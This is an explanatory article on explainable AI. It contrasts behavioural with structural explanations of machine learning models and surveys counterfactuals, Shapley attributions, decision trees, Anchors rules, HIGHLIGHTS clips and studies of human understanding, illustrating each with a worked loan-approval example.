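# Behavioural Explanations of Machine Learning Models and Whether They Improve Human Understanding

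## What makes an explanation behavioural rather than structural

A machine learning model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is fitted to data by a training procedure rather than written by a programmer. Banks use such models to assess loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and social media companies to rank posts. In a large model the rule consists of millions or billions of numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the model will do with a new case. The research field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to give developers, regulators and customers something they can understand.

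A behavioural explanation describes which outputs a model gives for which inputs, and anyone who can run the model can check it. A structural explanation describes the model's parts (its weights, rules, layers or circuits) and how they combine to give an output. Researchers disagree about which kind people need in order to understand a model, and the disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing the two fairly sharply.

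### One loan model, built twice

Suppose a bank has a model with two inputs, an applicant's yearly income and debt, both in whole thousands. The model approves the loan if income minus debt is at least 30 and refuses it otherwise. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20 gets the loan, but one with an income of 45 and the same debt does not.

The bank could build this model as a single rule that subtracts debt from income and approves the loan if the result is at least 30. It could also build a small neural network with one hidden unit, an intermediate value that never appears in the output. This unit computes max(0, income − debt − 29), and the network approves the loan when the unit is above zero. The unit equals 1 when the difference between income and debt is 30, so the network approves the loan, but it equals 0 when the difference is 29, so the network rejects it.

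The rule and the network give the same output for whole numbers but can differ for fractions. At a difference of 29.5, for example, the rule's output is "refuse", while the hidden unit equals 0.5 and the network's output is "approve". Whether two models "do the same thing" therefore depends on which inputs are included.

### The invariance test and the content test

An explanation passes the invariance test if it is the same for any two models that give the same output for every allowed input. For a rule and a neural network that always give the same outputs, the explanation "The model approves anyone with a debt of 20 and an income of 50 or more" passes because it is true of both. "The hidden unit stays at zero up to a difference of 29" fails because the rule has no hidden unit.

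The test has a precedent in work on feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each input feature contributed to an output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) called two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and proposed an axiom, implementation invariance, that requires identical attributions for any two such networks. A network often has more parameters than its task needs, so training from different starting points can produce different parameter values that compute the same function. They thought attributions should not change with such accidental differences. Two well-known methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, break the axiom because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. The chain rule makes a gradient independent of the layers in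 between, but it does not generally hold for finite differences.

An explanation passes the content test if it entails at least one output, for some stated input or group of inputs, that a person can check by running the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) bases an evaluation of language models on this idea. Human annotators read a question, the model's answer, and the model's self-explanation (its own account in words of why it gave that answer), then judged whether these entailed an answer to a new question. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't entail an answer to that question, so annotators had to mark such a case as one they could not simulate. When an explanation did entail an answer, the researchers compared that answer with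 the model's actual one.

An explanation can have content and still be false. "The model approves everyone with an income above 50" is false because the model refuses an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 40. The statement's merit is that one run of the model can show it is false. No run could disprove "The model weighs each applicant's finances with care", because it implies nothing about what the model will output. Yet it passes the invariance test, as does any statement vague enough to fit every model, so a behavioural explanation has to pass the test for content as well.

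A structural explanation typically fails the invariance test, but this is not a defect. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe mechanistic explanation, the scientific ideal behind much structural work, as an account of component parts, their causal interactions and their organisation. They contrast it with models that only re-describe the phenomenon. By that standard, "it approves at a difference of 30 or more" might not count as an explanation at all. They expect a mechanistic explanation to make control possible. For example, someone who wants to raise the network's threshold to 35 has to know that the hidden unit contains a 29 that must be changed to 34. Whether differences of implementation are incidental or central depends on what a person means to do with the model.

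### Where the main kinds of explanation fall

The table applies both tests to the most common kinds of explanation. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) lists several of them (examples, simplified models and feature relevance scores) among the explanations that people add to an opaque model after training.

| Kind | For the loan model | Same for the rule and the network? | Entails outputs that a run can check? |
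|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | income × 1, debt × −1, offset −29, then the maximum with 0 | No | Yes, all of them, after arithmetic |
| Decision tree that is itself the model | One split: is income − debt at least 30? | Yes as a condition, no as a procedure | Yes, all of them |
| Circuit | The path from both inputs through the hidden unit to the decision | No | Yes, for the inputs it covers |
| Surrogate model | A simpler model that imitates the decisions | Yes, if it learns from inputs and outputs alone | Yes, though some may be wrong |
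| Feature attribution | Income ½, debt ½ | Depends on the method | Very little |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With an income of 50 instead of 45, you would have got the loan" | Yes | Yes, for the changed input |
| Examples | Income 60, debt 20: approved. Income 45, debt 20: refused | Yes, if their selection ignores the internals | Yes, the cases shown |
| Behaviour description | "Applicants with no debt get the loan from an income of 30 upwards" | Yes | Yes, for the whole group |

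Weights are the clearest example of a structural explanation. Doubling every number inside the hidden unit changes the weights but none of the decisions. Weights pass the content test in principle, because the test is about what follows from an explanation and every output follows from the weights. But a person may be unable to work out those outputs. Chen and colleagues remark that raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of a model, yet people can hardly use them to predict it.

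A circuit is a set of units in a network, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define it as a subgraph with at least one path from input to output, and require a full explanation to include a mapping from the units' activity to the steps of an algorithm. They trained networks small enough to search every candidate. In a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid mappings. A structural explanation may therefore not be unique, even for one fixed network.

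Larger models show something similar. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three language models of one to two billion parameters on riddles that need two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar". For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activity with values from the riddle's first step, which pushed the model towards the intermediate answer, "Simba" in this example. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the riddles where overwriting the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. A report that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer would therefore be true but would not show which of them matter.

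However, there is evidence that functionally equivalent networks can share internal mechanisms. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a search for compact mechanisms of this kind and reports, among other results, a one-dimensional core for subject–verb agreement common to six language models. If such cores are widespread, some structural explanations would hold across many implementations in practice. They would still fail the invariance test, which requires an explanation to hold for every possible model with the same outputs. For example, the loan rule and the loan network both subtract debt from income, but a lookup table that lists the decision for each pair of income and debt values would give the same outputs without subtracting.

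Surrogate models tend to cause confusion because they have parts of their own. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the outputs of a complicated one. It may be a decision tree, for example, with visible splits that belong to the tree rather than to the model it imitates. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps match the model's internal mechanism. As a surrogate for the network, the threshold rule has perfect behavioural faithfulness but is wrong about the mechanism. A reader who takes it as a description of that mechanism has mistaken a behavioural explanation for a structural one.

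Counterfactual explanations, examples and behaviour descriptions differ mainly in how many cases they cover. The counterfactual in the table gives the model's output for one applicant with an income of 50. If it adds that 50 is the lowest income that would have worked, it also rules out incomes from 45 to 49. An example covers only one case, while a description of a group covers every member or gives a rate ("the model refuses four in ten applicants with a debt above 40") that can be checked on a sample of runs. An explanation can still depend on the model's structure if the method uses that structure to select cases. The prototype method in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) picks the stored case closest to the new one in the network's internal representation, so two networks with the same outputs for every input could produce different examples.

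### Why a small decision tree can be both

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one condition after another. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* that a tree therefore specifies both which inputs get which prediction and the order in which to check the conditions. For example, two trees might both predict yes exactly when conditions A and B hold, but one checks A first and the other checks B first. They give the same prediction for every input with no missing values, so no one could tell them apart from those predictions alone.

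The tree is a behavioural explanation when read as a set of conditions and a structural one when read as a procedure. A person can easily take in both in a small tree. The loan rule is the extreme case because it has only one part, which describes all of its behaviour. Belle and Papantonis treat the ability of a human to simulate a model and the ability to break it into understandable parts as separate levels of transparency, and a small tree has both. A tree stops serving both roles as it grows. If the tree for the loan model could split only on income or only on debt, never on their difference, it would need a separate income cut-off for each level of debt. It would be just as correct, but few people would recover "a difference of at least 30" from it.

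McTavish and colleagues also show how to represent a tree's predictions without its procedure. They convert the tree into a minimal logical formula, an "or" of "and"s, and prove that two trees receive the same formula exactly when they give the same predictions. When an algorithm listed all near-optimal trees for predicting rearrest from records of 6,907 people released from prison, it found an average of 12,785 trees but only 2,135 distinct patterns of prediction. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method for running the invariance test on trees. The method pairs each path in one tree with each path in the other that ends in a different prediction, and checks whether any input could follow both. If no such input exists for any pair, the trees are equivalent.

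The order of a tree's questions can affect its behaviour when inputs have gaps. If B is known to fail but nobody knows whether A holds, the tree that begins with A cannot proceed, while the tree that begins with B returns no. The two trees therefore behave differently if incomplete applications count as allowed inputs.

### Why Shapley scores have so little content

The best-known feature attributions are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, with the input features as the players. The method starts from a baseline input, switches features one at a time to the applicant's real values, and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's attribution is its average change over all possible orders of switching. The usual "marginal" version uses only the model's outputs, so it passes the invariance test.

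The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, is not purely behavioural, because it also uses how the training data divided at each split. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function and shows that this algorithm ranks their features differently, while their marginal scores are the same. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives two trees with identical predictions, but one feature's score has opposite signs in the two. US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main factors in the decision, as Filom and colleagues note, so two lenders using this algorithm could make identical decisions but send different reasons.

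We can apply the marginal version to the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The baseline is a person with an income of 40 and a debt of 40.

- With neither feature switched, the difference is 0 and the output is 0.
- With income alone switched, the difference is 60 − 40 = 20 and the output is 0.
- With debt alone switched, the difference is 40 − 20 = 20 and the output is 0.
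- With both switched, the difference is 40 and the output is 1.

Whichever feature is switched last brings the approval, so each gets a score of ½. The scores add up to the change in output, a property called completeness, so they show that the model approves the applicant and refuses the baseline person, but hardly anything else. They would still be ½ and ½ if the threshold were any whole number from 1 to 40 instead of 30. (Below 21, either switch alone is enough, so the feature switched first gets the credit, and the average is the same.) A bank that lends to anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 1 would therefore give this applicant the same explanation as a bank that requires a difference of at least 40.

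The scores depend on the baseline as well as the model. If the baseline person has a debt of 30 instead of 40, switching income alone yields a difference of 30 and an approval, so income scores 1 and debt scores 0. Debt still matters, since the applicant would lose the loan if it rose from 20 to 31. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the function x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced alongside their axiom, gives each variable ½ from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline.

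Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and a linearity condition, including SHAP (the standard software form of Shapley scores) and integrated gradients, when inputs are continuous and the model class is about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. In these cases, a user who sees only the scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at how the model responds when a feature changes near the input. Raising a feature with a positive score may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it. The theorem does not cover simple cases such as linear models. As a remedy, the researchers suggest querying the model many times, which amounts to collecting behaviour directly. For the applicant whose debt scored zero,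 one run with a debt of 31 would show how that change affects the output.

A bare list of Shapley scores is about a model's behaviour, but it isn't much of a behavioural explanation. Other attributions give the reader more information. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to the outputs around one input, and Hase and Bansal showed their participants its weights along with the intercept and the predicted output. With those additions, a reader can calculate a prediction for a nearby case, so the attribution in effect becomes a local surrogate.

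### Mental models and their two senses of "functional"

Understanding exists in the person who receives an explanation and is separate from the explanation itself. Psychologists and designers use the term "mental model" for the internal picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, stress that a mental model need not match the system's internals, because a person can have a working picture of a refrigerator's controls without knowing its thermodynamics.

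*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of a music recommender, distinguishes functional mental models from structural ones. A person with a functional model knows how to use something but not how it works in detail, while a structural model includes how and why it works. Other work uses "functional" to describe outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues use it that way for networks, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses "functional equivalence" for a match of inputs and outputs between a mind and a program, in contrast to a structural match of internal processes. A person can know how to use a system without being able to predict its outputs, or the reverse. A loan officer may know which fields to fill in and which button to press but be unable to say who will get a loan, and an auditor may predict every decision without ever having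 opened the software. In the broad sense that includes both, a functional mental model covers only what a system does or how to use it, while a structural one also covers how the system works inside.

The kind of explanation a person receives does not determine the kind of mental model they form. Someone who sees enough loan decisions may guess that the model subtracts debt from income, while someone who reads the network's weights may remember only that debt counts against an applicant. People can also operate a system well with a poor mental model of it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which people could control a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect.

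### How researchers measure understanding and effort

The most direct measure of understanding is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a new input, whether or not that output would be correct. For the loan model, a person might predict its decision for an applicant with income 48 and debt 15. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed this task in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, with the explanation shown next to the input. Hase and Bansal noted that many explanations reveal the output, so they tested people on different cases from the ones explained. They first measured how well people predicted without explanations. They also balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, because otherwise a person could score well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model.

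In counterfactual simulation, a person sees one input and its output, then predicts the output after the input has changed. For example, the person sees that an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 20 was refused a loan, then predicts the decision if the debt falls to 12. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally used the term for a harder task, in which the person names a change that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal turned this into a prediction task because it is easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a current version for question-answering models. It compares predictions made with and without the explanation, and measures the explanation's worth by the gain in accuracy. The procedure works equally well with a person or with another model standing in for a person, so every study should state which it used.

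Detecting a model's errors is a different skill from predicting its outputs. It requires judging whether an output is wrong, and a common failure is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output. Someone who knows the threshold of 30 can predict every loan decision without knowing which approved applicants will default. Popowski and colleagues treat predicting a model's behaviour and detecting its errors as distinct tasks. In an intermediate task, predicting failures, people say in advance which cases the model will get wrong. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists this task alongside predicting outputs as a way to measure mental models.

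Self-rated understanding is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least trustworthy. Hoffman and colleagues built the Explanation Satisfaction scale, a questionnaire that records how well users feel they understand a system. They warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and recommend using more than one measure of a mental model because the results may disagree. Hase and Bansal found that their participants' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. A larger recent study, *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), fits the warning about overestimation. It tested 455 people on heatmaps that mark the influential regions of an image, and found a mean accuracy of about 51% and a mean confidence of 73%.

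Researchers commonly measure cognitive effort, the mental work an explanation requires, in three ways. They may record how long people take, though a fast answer can mean that the explanation was easy or that the reader gave up. They may ask people to rate the mental demand themselves, as Labarta and colleagues did, though self-reports can be unreliable. Or they may count the units a reader has to hold in mind, such as rules, features or branches. This count needs no participants, but it describes the explanation and is only indirect evidence of the reader's effort. For example, the threshold rule for the loan has one subtraction and one comparison, while the network adds an offset and a maximum, but how much harder that makes it depends on whether the reader has met a maximum function before.

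## How behavioural explanations are made

Four common kinds of behavioural explanation come from running a model many times and reducing the results to something much smaller that a person can understand: a changed case, an error rate for a group, a few video clips or a rule. For example, a loan model that takes 100 possible incomes and 50 possible debts as inputs has 5,000 input-output pairs, but a one-sentence explanation to an applicant may cover only two of them. Readers tend to infer the rest, so it matters which runs a method keeps and why.

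### Counterfactuals

The loan model refuses an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 20, because the difference is only 25. To explain this with a counterfactual, a method needs the applicant's data, the output the applicant wanted, a way to query the model, and a definition of the distance between two inputs. It then looks for the closest input x′ that gets the wanted output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as

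min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's score for the new input, y′ is the wanted score and d is the distance from the original input x. A larger λ puts more weight on reaching the wanted score. The algorithm solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough. It also starts from several random points, since a single search can get stuck at an input that beats its neighbours but isn't the best overall. This version suits models whose score changes gradually. The loan model only approves or refuses, but it is small enough to check every pair.

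The difference between income and debt has to rise by 5. The applicant could raise income from 45 to 50, cut debt from 20 to 15, or move to an income of 48 and a debt of 18. The distance function determines which of these the applicant is told about. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the median, and adding up the results. Suppose this deviation is 10 for income and 4 for debt. The distance is then 5/10 = 0.5 for the change in income, 5/4 = 1.25 for the change in debt, and 3/10 + 2/4 = 0.8 for the mixture. The change in income has the smallest distance, so the applicant reads: "You were refused with an income of 45. With an income of 50, you would have got the loan." If the two deviations were swapped, the advice would be to cut debt to 15, even though the model would be the same.

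Wachter and colleagues encountered this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes to one student's data would have produced an average prediction instead of a slightly better one. With plain squared distance, the student's grade average fell from 3.1 to 1.5 and the exam score hardly changed. With the weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell from 39 to 34. The plain distance also produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for other students, and fractional values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. They avoided the fractional values by running the search once for each permitted value of race and keeping the closer result.

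A feature can matter a great deal and still be missing from the explanation. In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, even though the network was the same. Similarly, the sentence about the loan doesn't mention debt, although debt counts exactly as much as income. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes seven participants who wrongly took the features in the smallest change to be the most important ones for the original prediction.

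Applicants may also assume that the counterfactual will still hold if other things in their lives change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses an applicant who assumes it will hold if her income rises further than required, or once she is two years older. Both assumptions can be wrong for a complex model. In the loan model, extra income never harms an application, but a change in debt can. Someone who borrows 10 to retrain for a job that pays 50 will reapply with a debt of 30 and be refused again. The search for counterfactuals treats features as independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because an accurate causal model would be hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience.

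The counterfactual that a method returns may also not be the closest one, because practical algorithms only search locally for a nearby point with a different label (*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, 2025). If applicants are correctly told that an income of 58 would have got them the loan, they should not infer that 57 is too low. Even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) show how to find the closest counterfactual exactly for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. The output of such a model is constant within each of a large number of boxes in the input space, so the closest counterfactual lies on the nearest box with a different output. After indexing the boxes once, their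 algorithm finds it in milliseconds. The answer is exact only for a given distance measure, which somebody still has to choose.

### From one point to an interval

An exact counterfactual has a practical drawback, which is that it sits right on the boundary. The applicant who aims for 50 and reaches 49 gets nothing. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, search instead for a box of inputs that all get the wanted output. Their method needs one more ingredient, a radius ρ, and looks for the closest centre from which every point within ρ is safe. A box contains infinitely many points, so the algorithm alternates between proposing a centre and looking for the point that breaks it. With debt fixed at 20 and a radius of 2, it would go like this:

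1. The closest approved income is 50.
2. The worst point within 2 of it is 48, which the model refuses.
3. The closest income that can lose 2 and still get approval is 52.
4. The worst point within 2 of that is 50, which the model approves, so the search stops.

The applicant then reads, "With a debt of 20, any income from 50 to 54 would get you the loan." If debt may also vary by 2 in either direction, the worst case combines a lower income with a higher debt, and the income interval rises to 52–56. A larger radius gives people more room for error but requires them to make a larger change.

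Maragno and colleagues prove that the search converges for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks, under conditions that differ by model. The search handles numerical features and holds categorical ones fixed.

The upper limit of 54 comes from the radius, not the model, which would also approve 55 or 500. Because we know the loan rule, we can say that with a debt of 20, the model approves every income from 50 up. For an opaque model, we would need evidence about the higher incomes as well to say this. A box offers no protection if the bank changes the model. If the threshold rose from 30 to 35, even an applicant with an income of 54 and a debt of 20 would miss it by 1. Maragno and colleagues construct a similar example to show that tolerance of changes in the input does not imply tolerance of changes in the model.

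*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations that use points with explanations that use intervals, in a study of 236 people and a model of house prices. Each interval spanned 10% of a feature's scaled range. People estimated the true prices better with intervals than with no explanation, but no type of explanation made them better at predicting the model's output.

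### Behaviour descriptions

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) gives the examples of a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and a captioning system that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. To describe a model this way, developers need its outputs and the correct answers for a set of test cases.

Suppose a bank has a second model, which predicts whether borrowers will repay, and tests it on 2,000 past borrowers. The model is right about 1,800 of them, or 90%. The developers then look for groups where it does worse. They may start from a hunch, from users' complaints, or from software that searches for combinations of features with high error. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target of such a search as a group whose average error exceeds the overall average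 by a set margin and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret the group. The paper uses separate validation data because a deep model may fit its training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors there to study.

The search turns up the self-employed. The model is right about 120 of the 200 self-employed borrowers, and the description reads: "The model is right about 60% of self-employed borrowers, compared with 90% of borrowers overall." (It must then be right about 1,680 of the other 1,800, or 93%.)

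The bank should check the sample size before showing this to anyone. With 120 right out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%, well below 90%. With 6 right out of 10, the rate would still be 60%, but the interval would run from about 31% to 83%.

The problem is even greater than that if the developers looked at many groups and picked the worst. When a model's true accuracy is 90%, a group of ten borrowers has only about a 1.3% chance of containing six or fewer correct predictions. But among 100 separate groups of ten, the chance that at least one has so few is about 72%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), on failure audits of language models, therefore requires separating the step that proposes a group from the step that validates it. The bank could search for weak groups in one half of its data and measure them in the other.

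A well-measured accuracy rate can still hide differences within the group. A model that is right about 60% of self-employed borrowers might be right about 85 of the 100 with long-standing accounts and only 35 of the 100 without, yet both groups would get the same warning. The bank also knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so the 60% may not apply to those it turned away. People can use the rate to judge how much to trust a prediction, but not to work out what the model will predict for a particular borrower. A more useful description would add the direction of the errors, for instance that most are predictions of default for people who went on to repay.

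This is close to what Cabrera and colleagues mean when they ask for "actionable" descriptions, which help people decide whether and how to override an output. They also want descriptions to be simple and to cover only behaviours that are common or have serious consequences. They tested the idea on 225 people, using mock outputs instead of a real model. They told participants who saw the outputs that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was 73.33% accurate on the 30 cases because ten came from two groups where they had deliberately made it less accurate. They chose these groups in advance, so the experiment could test how people use a description but not whether developers would find the right groups to describe.

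### Selected examples of an agent's behaviour

An agent acts many times in a row, and each action affects the situations it meets next, so a single input and output may reveal little about its behaviour. A full recording may be hours long and mostly uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018) proposed *HIGHLIGHTS*, an algorithm that picks out short clips to summarise how an agent behaves.

The algorithm needs a simulator, the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the agent's action values. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

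I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Here is an invented example from a game like Pac-Man, in which a player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them. Eating a power pellet lets the player eat the ghosts for a while.

| State | Best action | Worst action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | Left, 300 | Right, 290 | 10 |
| Ghost one step to the right | Left, 280 | Right, 40 | 240 |
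| Power pellet one step up | Up, 520 | Down, 330 | 190 |

If there is room for two clips, the viewer sees the ghost and the power pellet but not the corridor, because it hardly matters which way the agent turns there. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations of each agent and kept five clips of 40 states each, with some of the action before and after the important state. Participants were better at telling strong agents from weak ones with these clips than with randomly chosen ones.

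The top clips can be repetitive. Suppose the agent next meets a ghost one step below it, with a gap of 220. The basic algorithm would drop the power pellet, whose gap is the smallest in the summary, and leave two narrow escapes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state's gap with that of the most similar state already in the summary. Here, the most similar state is the first ghost encounter, whose gap of 240 is larger, so the algorithm leaves out the new state and keeps the power pellet.

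The method's weakness is that it depends on the agent's own estimates. If a badly trained agent put the value of walking into the ghost at 270 instead of 40, the gap would shrink to 10 and the method might omit the clip the viewer most needs to see. Amir and Amir warn that low-quality agents may not recognise states that people consider important. The selection also fails the invariance test, because two agents could make identical moves but have different action values.

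The gap is less useful when there are many possible actions, since one of them is nearly always terrible, even if the agent would never choose it. The clips also don't show how often a situation occurs, so someone who watches five close encounters may think the agent is reckless. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that states with a large gap are not necessarily the ones an agent should aim for. In its Pac-Man examples, they were mostly moments right beside the food or fairly close to a ghost. The method is still a common baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries of agents against it.

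For classifiers, "selected examples" often means examples from the training data. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) chooses them by their influence, an estimate of how the model's error on the case in question would change if the example had been missing from training. If a model classifies a message as spam, the user sees training messages that supported or opposed the decision. Their labels come from the training data and may differ from the model's outputs for the same messages. These examples help to trace a mistake to its source, but they are not a sample of the model's behaviour.

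### Rules with coverage and precision

A rule can cover far more cases than a counterfactual or a clip, provided that the reader knows when it applies and how often it fails. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, built a method around these two quantities. Given an input x and a rule A that x satisfies, they generate variations z of the input and define

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

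coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate, it generates inputs that satisfy the conditions, runs the model on them and counts how often the output stays the same. It keeps the ten best candidates and extends them in turn, using most of its model runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. The true precision usually cannot be computed exactly, so the method accepts a rule once the sample gives enough confidence that its precision is above the threshold.

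The loan model approves the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20. In this example, the variations have whole-number incomes from 0 to 99 and debts from 0 to 49, with all pairs equally likely. There are only 5,000 pairs, so we can calculate the figures exactly.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 45.5% | 100% |
| Income at least 60 | 90.5% | 40% |
| Income at least 60, debt at most 40 | 96.6% | 32.8% |
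| Income at least 60, debt at most 30 | 100% | 24.8% |

Of these four, the method would return the third: "If income is at least 60 and debt is at most 40, the model approves." The reader can also tell whom the rule covers, which is an advantage over a list of feature weights with no clear limits. For example, the rule doesn't cover someone with an income of 55.

The rule has a precision of 96.6%, and all 55 exceptions are clustered where income is between 60 and 69 and debt is between 31 and 40. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 40, for example, satisfies the rule but is refused. If many of the bank's real applicants are in that range, the rule will fail much more than 3.4% of the time, because the precision holds only for the distribution that generated the variations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that realistic variations can be hard to produce. To vary an image, they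 kept part of it and superimposed another image on the rest, which produced some bizarre scenes in which the network confidently identified beagles.

Two rules can also conflict. The rule "If income is at most 62 and debt is at least 38, the model refuses" has a precision of 100% and covers the same applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 40. Ribeiro and colleagues think such conflicts are unlikely and suggest raising the precision threshold if they occur. Here, a threshold of 100% would replace the approval rule with the last one in the table and remove the overlap.

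Cases near a decision boundary are also hard to explain because they can need very specific rules. In one income dataset, the model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the rule explaining that prediction needed nine conditions, including his country and occupation. Readers learn very little from such a specific rule except that the case is borderline.

The software does not always optimise the objective in its definition. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default version for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more. *MAnchors* (2025) keeps the original objective but reuses earlier rules to speed up the search.

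### Rules taken from a specification

Anchors derives its rules from a model's observed behaviour. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, July 2026) instead takes its rules from a document that describes what a system should do. It builds on behaviour-driven development, in which software and hardware developers write scenarios describing the expected behaviour before they implement it. Each scenario has three parts: "Given" for the context, "When" for the trigger and "Then" for the result. A scenario for the loan model might be "Given an applicant for a loan, when income minus debt is at least 30, then the system approves."

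To answer a question such as "Why did this person get the loan?", the method first translates it into the vocabulary of the scenarios. It then finds the scenarios whose "Then" part includes the event and keeps those whose other parts best match the case. Finally, it turns their conditions into a sentence such as "The system approved the loan because income minus debt was at least 30." Running the system can show that this sentence is false, so it passes the content test. But the rule comes from the document, which the system may not follow.

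The loan network, for example, approves at a difference of 29.5, although the scenario requires 30. The selection step would still find the approval scenario and offer a condition that the applicant does not meet. In other cases, the document may have no scenario for what the system did. Dominik and Drechsler allow for incomplete specifications, but they can explain only the behaviour that someone has specified. For questions about a particular run, they also require the implementation to be "close enough to the specification". Automated tests can compare the implementation with the specification, but only on the examples that developers think to run. The gap is likely to be wider for a machine learning model, because the model learns its rule from data, while a scenario records what its developers wanted it to learn.

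Their case study uses a simulated processor based on RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. The processor raises an error when a program tries to store data at a misaligned address. The address must be divisible by 4 for a 32-bit value and by 2 for a 16-bit value. Three scenarios specified this behaviour. Dominik and Drechsler first asked when such errors occur in general, and combined the conditions of all three scenarios into one answer. They then asked why a function failed with the address 34 after working with 0, 12 and 24. The best match was the scenario for storing a 32-bit value, and the explanation was that 34 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. They added a counterfactual from the earlier runs, that the address 24 causes no error.

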